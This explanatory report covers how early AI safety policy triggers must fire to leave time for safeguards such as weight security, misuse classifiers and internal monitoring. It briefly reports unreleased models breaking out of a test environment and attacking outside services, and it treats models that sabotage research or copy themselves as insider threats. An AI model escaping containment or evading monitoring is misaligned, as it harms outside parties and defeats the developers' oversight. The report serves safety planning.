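# How early AI risk triggers must fire to leave time for safeguards

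## What is safeguard lead time, and why must a trigger fire before the danger point?

Safeguard lead time is the time between an AI developer's decision to build a protective measure and the day that measure works. It matters for published AI safety policies, in which developers name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promise to test for them and to strengthen protection for any model that has them. Some of that protection can take years to build. A developer that starts only after a test finds a dangerous ability will have a dangerous model on its servers until the protection is ready, so policy writers have to decide how much earlier the work should begin.

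### How a safety policy works

Most of these policies are based on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless stronger safeguards are in place. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a capable model, such as protection against theft, filters on its use, or containment during training.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could coach someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold if its coaching would give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent, with perhaps $50,000 and six months of work. Its developer may then release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be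 highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached the capability threshold. Nobody can run the ideal test, which would have volunteers make a real weapon, so developers mostly rely on quicker tests that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may or may not be able to, so the developer needs a rule for what happens when a model does well. The trigger is the condition that obliges the developer to act, and it can be set at or below the capability threshold.

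By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, and nine of them used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. US aviation rules instead limit risk itself: the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider such limits more principled, but they find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Training compute is far easier to measure, and developers can forecast it early enough to give advance notice, but it is a poor guide to danger.

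### Where the idea came from

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first major AI developer to publish a "responsible scaling policy". The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team became METR, had suggested that companies adopt such policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and gives the aim as keeping protective measures ahead of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have. This implies that the safeguards must come first, but METR did not specify how many months earlier.

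Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second level and promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models outgrew the precautions it could put in place. Anthropic noted that the comparison is limited, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. Around the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic described an imaginary car industry in which each new model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. Engineers in that industry would have to prepare for the rocket boost before seeing one.

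OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. By then the approach was commonly called "if-then commitments". In the Carnegie Endowment's general form, if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to put them in place. Much of the appeal comes from the condition, because people who think the danger is close can expect the commitment to bring protection soon, while people who think it is remote can sign up expecting to do little more than some testing.

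Legislators and regulators have since adopted parts of the scheme. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached, but it does not specify how far ahead of the model that tier must be. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to the version history reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, so its 2023 promises are evidence of how the idea began, not of what the company promises now.

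### Four dates

In a hypothetical example of the timing problem, a test result meets a developer's trigger on 1 March. Managers weigh the result for two months, then approve a safeguard on 1 May, and work on it begins. On 1 August the developer finishes training a model that has the dangerous capability. The safeguard starts working on 1 March of the following year.

The lead time in this case is ten months, from 1 May to 1 March of the following year. The trigger fires on 1 March, five months before the model becomes able to do the harm on 1 August. For the seven months after 1 August, the model can do the harm and the safeguard does not yet work.

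Approving the safeguard on the day the trigger fired would have shortened the unprotected period only from seven months to five. To eliminate that period without speeding up approval or building, the trigger would have had to fire on 1 August of the year before, twelve months before the capability appeared.

Suppose instead that the developer had set its trigger exactly at the capability threshold. The trigger would fire on 1 August at the earliest, leaving the model unprotected for a year. That assumes the developer tests the model that day, but developers test at intervals. The evaluation interval is the time, or the amount of further training, between two rounds of testing. If the model reaches the threshold just after one round, the trigger will not fire until the next, and that wait adds to the time the model is unprotected.

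"The capability arrives" also means different things for different safeguards. Filters on a model's use have to work before anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff. Protection against theft has to work as soon as the model exists, because a thief can steal it before release. Anthropic drew this distinction in 2023 when it required containment measures for storing a model and deployment measures for using one. Delaying a release gives the developer more time to prepare filters, but not to prepare protection against theft.

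The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledged in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that biological, chemical, nuclear and advanced cyber risks "may take significant resources and lead-time to address in advance of deployment". It put no figure on the lead time. Some of that time can go to hiring the people who will build the safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic on how its security, trust and safety, and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing its next level of protection before the models that needed it arrived.

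### Two meanings of "threshold"

Much of the confusion about timing arises because "threshold" can mean either the point where harm becomes possible or the point where work on safeguards must start. The two points would coincide if safeguards took no time to build, but the longer safeguards take, the earlier work must start.

Published policies have used "threshold" to mean either the point of harm or the point at which a developer must act. Google DeepMind uses the first sense, defining its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted by METR, used the second: "A Capability Threshold tells us when we need to upgrade our protections." The Frontier Model Forum uses both senses in one brief, describing thresholds in general as signs that further action is warranted and capability thresholds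 as levels where risk may become unacceptable. A reader who mistook the capability threshold for the signal to act would conclude that a developer may wait for unacceptable risk before acting.

OpenAI's 2023 framework separated the trigger from the danger point more clearly than most. In it, OpenAI promised to harden security if a model reached "high" risk or was forecast to reach it, and to finish the work by the time it did. A forecast could therefore start the work before the model reached high risk, which was the deadline.

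The capability threshold stays at the danger point, and the developer sets a lower warning level whose only purpose is to trigger safeguard work early. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. The Carnegie Endowment describes the same approach, in which a commitment can leave a buffer by taking effect when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present.

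An early warning level makes a developer spend money on protection that its current models do not need, and if the feared capability never comes, the money is wasted. METR worried in 2023 that people might fail to design tests that catch early signs reliably without constant false alarms. A trigger that fires too readily also weakens the appeal of if-then commitments, which sceptics accepted on the understanding that costly measures would wait for evidence. These are good reasons to keep the buffer no larger than the lead time requires, but they do not justify leaving it out.

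A developer can limit the danger from a late trigger by pausing training and withholding the model until the safeguard works, though it loses time and money. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on a promise to do this. But a pause replaces lead time only if it is certain to happen and the model is secure. Thieves can still take a model that the developer has already trained, unless the developer deletes it. Pause commitments also allowed exceptions from the start. METR suggested language that would let a developer continue in some scenarios if its competitors' progress posed unacceptable risks, provided it admitted openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. A developer with enough notice has less need for either the pause or the exception.

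### Model weights and the five security levels

The most commonly discussed safeguard is protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, according to figures cited by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. A thief with the weights would avoid that cost and need only enough computing power to run the model, at a fraction of a cent per thousand words or so. The thief could also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

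RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based on the attacker each level should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Example of a measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, such as those of hobbyist hackers | Staff log in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
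| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

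RAND's definitions are less confident at the top of the scale. They describe the first four levels as protection that can "likely" thwart the attacker, but SL5 only as protection that someone could plausibly claim does so. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, and a few doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach and warned that some of the work might take years. The first revision of a detailed standard for it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came only afterwards. That standard is still unfinished, so companies can hardly finish building to it.

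### Measuring the distance to a threshold

In 2023, Anthropic chose to measure its safety buffer in effective compute, which it defined as roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If a developer doubles the computation and finds a method that gets twice as much out of each unit, effective compute grows fourfold.

Anthropic promised to run new tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer between the trigger and the danger point. A model that just missed the trigger in one round of tests could therefore grow fourfold before the next round and still be short of the danger point. The remaining factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) was meant to let training continue safely while the tests ran. The buffer did not include time to build safeguards, because Anthropic planned to pause if they were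 not ready.

Lead time is measured in months, and effective compute does not convert directly into months. Two other measures help with the conversion. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, a model with a two-hour time horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The doubling time is how long a measured quantity takes to double. If the time horizon grows from two hours in January to four hours in May, its doubling time is four months.

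Suppose a developer believed that models become dangerous at a horizon of sixteen hours and set its warning level at four hours. The gap is two doublings, which would take eight months if the horizon doubled every four months. If managers needed two months to decide on a safeguard and builders needed ten months to make it, the safeguard would be ready four months too late. If the doubling time fell to three months right after the warning, the gap would last only six months.

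## Why do general scales of AI progress carry no lead time?

Besides the warning levels in safety policies, researchers and companies have drawn up general scales of how advanced AI is. Most lead up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A system's position on one of these scales describes how advanced it is but doesn't require anyone to act. A developer can't use the scales to tell when to start building a safeguard, even though their numbered steps make them look like safety policies.

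### Google DeepMind's grid and OpenAI's five levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper. They hoped it would make discussion of AI clearer, as the standard levels of driving automation had done for self-driving cars. The scale is a grid with two axes. One grades how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. The other separates narrow systems, which do one task or a few, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

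| Level | Minimum performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | Better than half of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent of skilled adults | AlphaGo |
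| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT was already competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues placed it at Level 1 because it was still weak at most other tasks, including mathematics. They did not choose a set of tasks for deciding a system's level, and they hesitated to fix the share it must pass, though they expected that share to be very high. Two people with the same results could therefore put a system at different levels.

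OpenAI showed employees its own scale of AI progress on 9 July 2024, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five levels: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organizations, which do the work of an organization. OpenAI believed it was at the first level and close to the second. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in Bloomberg that executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and might change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. OpenAI appears not to have published a revised version since.

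Several scales have followed Google DeepMind's, and they mostly improve the measurement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed several grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of criteria and benchmarks, they objected to a scale on which a system could only be narrow or general. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) replaces levels with a score from 0 to 100 percent that weights ten cognitive abilities equally. A system scores 100 percent when it matches a well-educated adult.

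The most recent successor, Google DeepMind's own *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on each faculty, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and plotting how many of those people the system outperforms. The resulting profile of strengths and weaknesses holds more information than a single level, but their procedure ends there. They add that cognitive tests do not replace tests of a system in the setting where people will use it.

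### What a level leaves out

To work as a safety trigger, a level would need an action to take, a person responsible for it, a deadline, and enough margin to finish the work in time. Level 3 for general systems, "Expert AGI", has none of these. Morris and colleagues expect job losses and economic disruption at that level, and the most extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, mainly at Levels 4 and 5. But no developer has to build anything when a system becomes an Expert AGI, so there is no work to assign or schedule.

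The distance between two levels cannot serve as the margin either, because it measures skill, not time. A system might take years or a few months to climb from the 50th percentile to the 90th. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be uneven and could speed up once systems learn new skills on their own.

A general level can also miss the ability that matters. A model could give dangerous help with a pathogen but still have a low overall level because it performs poorly at most other tasks. Morris and colleagues note that a system might be dangerous if it became strong in chemical engineering before it became strong in ethical reasoning.

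Safety policies fill these gaps to varying degrees. According to METR, they include tests for severe risks, security measures, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. The Frontier Model Forum warns that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc if thresholds are not set in advance.

Descriptive scales can be revised ad hoc. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Levels of AGI has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or benchmarks, and that certification remains tied to the institution that wrote the scale. This matters little when a scale only describes progress, but a developer with the same freedom over a trigger could move the trigger as its model approached it.

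### Why a label can be late and a trigger cannot

A label is just as accurate when someone applies it two years late. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If he is right, people will have lived with AGI for about two years before agreeing to call it that. Similarly, economists often date the start of a recession months after it began, and the delay doesn't make the date less accurate.

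If a trigger fires late, the safeguard will also be late unless someone can speed up the work. The model then goes months without a safeguard, even if everyone later agrees on when the trigger should have fired.

How much notice a trigger must give depends on how long its safeguard takes to build. If a developer expects a dangerous capability in March 2029, work on a filter that takes two months to build must start by January 2029, and work on a secure data centre that takes two years must start by March 2027. A general scale of AI progress has no safeguards attached to its levels, so it has no building time to allow for. Adding a safeguard and its building time to a level would turn that level into a trigger.

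A general scale can do without lead time only while nothing depends on its labels. Morris and colleagues hoped that shared definitions would help regulators write clear criteria. If a legislature required a licence for every "Competent AGI", a late classification would leave unlicensed systems in use, so regulators would need advance notice of that level, as with any other trigger.

### One test result under both systems

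Suppose a developer tests a model on 1 March and finds that it detects software flaws better than 90 percent of skilled professionals. Under Levels of AGI, the model is now an expert at that task, but its overall level does not change because that depends on most tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers record such mixtures of levels in a model's documentation, so the developer adds a line there. If its staff do not analyse the result until 1 June, the only effect is that they add the line three months late.

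Now suppose the developer's safety policy makes the same score a warning level. The developer believes that a model better than 99 percent of professionals could cause severe harm without strict access controls, which take six months to build. Suppose also that a successor model reaches that capability threshold on 1 October. If work on the controls starts on 1 March, they are ready on 1 September, a month before the successor reaches the threshold. If staff do not analyse the result until 1 June and work starts then, the controls are ready on 1 December, and the successor is without them for two months.

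GPT-6 Astra received both kinds of judgement in 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI. The test scores did not settle the question either. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7 percent when it could not. People can argue for years about what those scores mean, and the argument itself would not make anyone less safe.

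OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports preliminary evidence on 7 August that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyberattack capability. Without waiting for a settled answer, OpenAI required more secure research environments for work on the model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59.2 percent.

### Goals with dates, and a ladder with safeguards

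OpenAI's goals for automating its own research are a harder case because they have dates. In autumn 2025 the company said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to its figures, people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Critics could reasonably dispute the word "intern", but as with AGI, no safeguard has to be ready when that dispute is settled.

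The second goal is more useful for planning because it gives a date, March 2028, for a capability that has not arrived. That date was eighteen months away when OpenAI met the first goal, which is enough time to build a safeguard that takes a year but not one that takes two. However, the goal does not include any safeguard that must be ready by then. To turn it into a trigger, OpenAI would have to list the safeguards an automated researcher needs, estimate how long each takes to build, and count back from March 2028.

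OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors, and promised to slow or stop development of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. In a companion essay, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These statements commit OpenAI to act if safeguards are missing, but they do not specify when work on the safeguards must start. A target also rewards speed. If researchers reach the second goal six months early, they have succeeded, but the people building safeguards have six fewer months to finish.

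Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels are a hard case for a different reason. They were numbered like a general scale of progress, but Anthropic specified how it would contain and deploy models at each level. It also promised to define each level before its models reached the one below it. The promise mattered because nobody can build safeguards to a standard that doesn't exist yet.

This rule gave Anthropic one level's notice to write the requirements, but the time between levels is not fixed. If models moved up a level in six months and the protection took a year, Anthropic could have defined the level as promised and still been six months late with the protection. Anthropic dealt with that risk separately, by testing at set intervals and promising to pause.

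### Can a ladder still give early evidence?

Morris and colleagues suggested that a future AGI benchmark could include test items matched to the dangerous abilities in Anthropic's safety levels, which would tie points on their scale to specific risks and safeguards. They leaned towards testing abilities such as deception and advanced biochemistry, although they worried that malicious actors could use a public benchmark to improve those abilities. The items would give a developer evidence for a trigger, but the developer could score them without working out the model's overall level, so the scale itself would add little.

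A general score is more useful as a reason to examine a model more closely. Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute this way, as a first filter that picks out models for further scrutiny. A developer could do the same with a general scale by running its dangerous-capability tests early whenever a model rises a level. A false alarm would then lead to one extra round of testing, which costs far less than an unnecessary secure data centre. The method fails if the dangerous ability appears before the general score moves, which is a real possibility given the uneven capability profiles that Burnell and colleagues expect.

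Pachocki has proposed attaching consequences to a general measure that now only describes progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes his plan, which uses perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

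Pachocki acknowledged that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A perplexity limit could therefore help developers time safeguards needed for any new ability, such as monitoring or protection of model weights. But they could not use it to decide whether to spend the months before the limit building filters against biological weapons or restrictions on hacking tools.

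## How long do the main safeguards take to build?

To set a trigger early enough before a dangerous capability arrives, a developer needs to know how long each safeguard takes to build. Anthropic's first strong filters to block help with biological weapons took at least seven months. Estimates of the time needed to protect model weights from the most capable states range from one year to about five, and no AI company is known to have that protection.

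These figures vary in reliability. Some are dated records of finished work, some are plans with deadlines that developers set for themselves, and some are guesses about work that may not have begun. Records are scarce because companies rarely publish when they started building a safeguard.

### Protecting weights from criminals and insiders

For a 2024 study of AI model weight security, RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The urgent measures it listed for AI companies included keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running a programme to catch disloyal employees. RAND judged that companies could complete most of the urgent measures within about a year if they made them a priority, but it expected more difficulty with confidential computing, which protects data even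 while a chip is processing it.

Several of the urgent measures are central to SL3, which is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, so a year is a reasonable guess for building the core of SL3 from where companies stood in 2024. RAND gave no figure for the whole of SL3 or for SL4, which is harder. According to RAND, a company at SL4 can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so it has to build the protection into specialised hardware and may have to change how it sets up its data centres.

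AI companies seem to have needed more than a year to reach SL3. In *Security Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at about SL2 in December 2024, mainly because he assumed that around 1,000 employees at such companies could work with the weights. He thought Google might have reached SL3, and he expected the leading US companies to follow in 2026. Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead an industry project on weight security, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Both are personal estimates, and Thiergart said that companies do not publish this information.

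### Protecting weights from the most capable states

RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. It wrote that developing and installing the critical measures might take "significant time (e.g., five years)", but it gave the figure as an example and did not publish a calculation behind it. It recommended starting soon on the slowest items, such as completely isolated networks and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it.

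RAND normally advises companies to finish one security level before investing in the next. But it advises a company that has to climb several levels within a few years to identify the slow measures in the higher levels and start them early, alongside the easier work.

Two years later, in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND was more optimistic about sites built only for inference, which means running a model after training has finished. RAND believes that developers can build such sites at SL5 today with proven technology. Data would pass through devices that allow traffic in only one direction, and engineers would check the most important components with mathematical proofs. Operators would have to accept fixed software, limited connections and little physical access, so RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Detailed design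 and prototyping have not yet begun, and the study's summary gives no construction time.

This is consistent with the 2024 study, which was pessimistic about models that interact with the internet, but it means the lead time for SL5 depends on what the developer wants to do with the model. A developer could lock a finished model in an inference site and run it there. Researchers who are still training the model, changing its code and running experiments on it need far more access, and they are the people an SL5 programme would mostly have to accommodate. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al.) names a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case.

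That draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to adopt it now. The group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives an activation time of three to six months.

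The task force divides the lead time into years of preparation, which interfere little with research, and a few months of activation, when staff would have to change how they work. Suppose a company needs SL5 by 1 January 2030, activation takes six months, and the slowest preparation is a new chip feature that takes three years. The company must order the chip feature by 1 July 2026, but managers can wait until 1 July 2029 to decide on activation. A trigger that fires six months before the danger point would leave enough time for activation but would come three years too late to order the chip feature. The company therefore needs two triggers for this safeguard, or it must begin preparation without waiting for one.

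The activation time is an untested goal, because no company has completed the preparation. The task force thinks that, on the current path, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, March 2028, falls at or before the start of the task force's window.

### Faster estimates and their assumptions

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, says the United States would still be years away from protecting its AI systems if national security depended on it tomorrow. To shorten the wait, he proposes a two- to three-year programme, coordinated by the White House, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Like the task force, he wants companies and the government to have the option of SL5, without anyone being required to use it at once.

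Under his plan for buildings, government agencies would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then pay for small pilot sites, and only then build at full scale, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The pilot sites would run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, they could also store and protect a model found to be dangerous after training, years before the full-scale site opened.

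There is little sign that the sprint has started. In 2026, IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, was still recommending that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility.

Dean gives the shortest estimate, about twelve months to move from SL3 to SL5. In his scenario, the leading US company and the government start this work after China steals the company's most advanced model in early 2027. He assumes that the government makes it a top priority and that AI systems with superhuman cybersecurity skills are available by then. Security professionals he polled at workshops tended to think that SL5 would need top-priority government help and more than six months, which is consistent with both twelve months and five years.

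Dean's estimate of twelve months is hard to reconcile with the task force's view that security features in AI chips take years to develop. The task force says a company must approach the chip maker while the design can still be changed. Current chips are not secure enough. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection of data in memory depends on a separate processor, and commercial security designs do not protect against an attacker who can physically handle the hardware. A company might avoid waiting for new chips by restricting its existing ones to a fixed set of programs that engineers have checked for ways to leak data. The task force considers this promising but warns that it may be more complicated for the company to set up. Dean's estimate is therefore most plausible if suitable chips are already on the way when the emergency begins.

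All of these estimates concern weights. Research methods are harder to protect, because a thief needs only to copy a few pages of notes or hire someone who remembers the methods, while weights fill terabytes of storage. In July 2026, RAND warned that stealing these methods could save a rival years of work. In Dean's scenario, the leading US company does not secure its methods against the strongest attackers until 2028, after it has secured its weights.

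### Anthropic's dated security goals

Anthropic has published dated safety goals since February 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists the current goals and *Previous goals* (2026) lists the superseded ones, so outsiders can compare its deadlines with what happened. However, Anthropic assesses its own progress and withholds some details to avoid helping attackers.

The broadest security goal is a programme to harden internal systems against theft of model weights and tampering with training. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The goal existed by 5 May 2026 and cannot be older than the first goals, which date from February 2026, so the plan allows fourteen to sixteen months. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added work on the physical security of data centres, which it said mattered more as it began building its own. It did not change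 the deadline.

A second project explores isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world. On 2 April, Anthropic promised an inventory of the components it would need, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September to free staff and resources for the hardening programme. This extended a six-week task to six months. Estimates of technical difficulty leave out delays like this one, which came from prioritising one safeguard over another.

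When Anthropic moved the deadline, it also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. If that is right, a developer that waits for clear evidence of danger before starting to build them will be too late.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, which its archive lists as completed on 30 September. It had made the inventory, begun using the listed controls, and built trial environments to measure how much isolation slows people down. It had not focused on the matching physical controls, though the original description included them, and its update gives no costs or timelines. Physical controls are among the slowest parts of SL5 to build, so the prototype is least informative about the work with the longest lead times.

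Anthropic also said that it would soon run models in isolated environments. It did not say whether it still doubted that isolated networks were feasible. The two positions are compatible if it plans to run finished models in isolation before it isolates research, which is also the easier order according to RAND's analysis.

A third project did meet its date. By 30 September, Anthropic had a working prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced the model. The prototype took about six months to build and runs on the systems that serve Anthropic's customers. Anthropic first called the technique "provable inference" and now calls it "inference verification".

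Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It hopes to have met most of its goals by then, but the hardening programme is due several months later, so AI with this ability could arrive before the programme is finished, even if the work stays on schedule.

### Filters against misuse

A company can build a filter faster than a secure data centre because a filter needs no new building or chip. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. They intervene when a conversation turns to dangerous help, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. They check each answer while the main model writes it, so users don't have to wait for a check at the end.

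Anthropic said in an October 2024 note accompanying its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its teams were already building the system. The plan had four layers: access controls that gave vetted partners looser filters, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring for what the classifiers missed, and a response team to patch newly discovered ways around them. Anthropic researchers described the classifiers publicly in early 2025, and the company activated them in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 safeguards.

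Seven months passed between the note and deployment. The full lead time was longer, because work had begun before the note and the classifiers depended on earlier research. Seven months is therefore a minimum for a company's first strong filter, and this company had been preparing for this level since 2023.

Later versions of a classifier probably take less time to build. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and the results cover three generations of them. Some of these may have been in service before April, so the dates don't give an exact replacement time, but they suggest that replacing a classifier takes months at most.

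Testing takes up a good part of the schedule, and Anthropic has found a way to shorten it. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find holes in its classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it had been paying to do so. It was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem. It finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months, almost three months early. The automated system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons and took 24 to 48 hours, while the outside testers had taken weeks to months. Anthropic made this assessment itself and plans to publish the details later.

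The system tests biological weapons filters, and the time it saves might not carry over to other dangers. In hacking, for example, a request to find a flaw in a program can come from an attacker or from the engineer responsible for fixing it, so a developer has to decide which users to trust as well as which requests to block.

### Monitoring and containing models inside the company

Filters for customers do little when a company's own researchers use a dangerous model, or when a model acts against its instructions. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services. Safeguards against these risks include recording what models and staff do, searching the records for warning signs, and limiting what a model can access.

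Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. That deadline is at most about ten months after it first published the goals. Anthropic has not reported finishing this work. It has set the same deadline for a mostly or fully automated system for investigating attacks by its users, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

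Another goal, due on 1 October 2026, was to check whether models behave as Anthropic intends. Anthropic ran the checks, published results and then retired the goal, although it had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than planned. It had also tried reviewing training data regularly, but stopped because it found nothing that existing checks had missed.

Restrictions take effect much sooner than new systems do. OpenAI's August 2026 restrictions on its GPT-6 Astra work, for example, took effect within about a week. A developer can impose such limits quickly because they mostly involve stopping work, but it gives up research for as long as they last.

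There is no common containment standard yet that could shorten the work. The SL5 draft treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against foreign spies would also work against such a model, but the task force has left measures specific to AI for later versions.

### What makes a safeguard slow

Hardware and buildings take longest because the developer depends on other people's schedules. The task force bases its physical requirements on US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, which have controlled entrances and shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out. A company must also inspect components for tampering and vet its suppliers. It can't easily add shielding or new entrances to a data centre that is already running.

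The task force proposes five grades of vetting for staff, and only people in the highest grade could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. It is unsure whether private companies can vet people thoroughly enough without government help, possibly under new laws. Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, but others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

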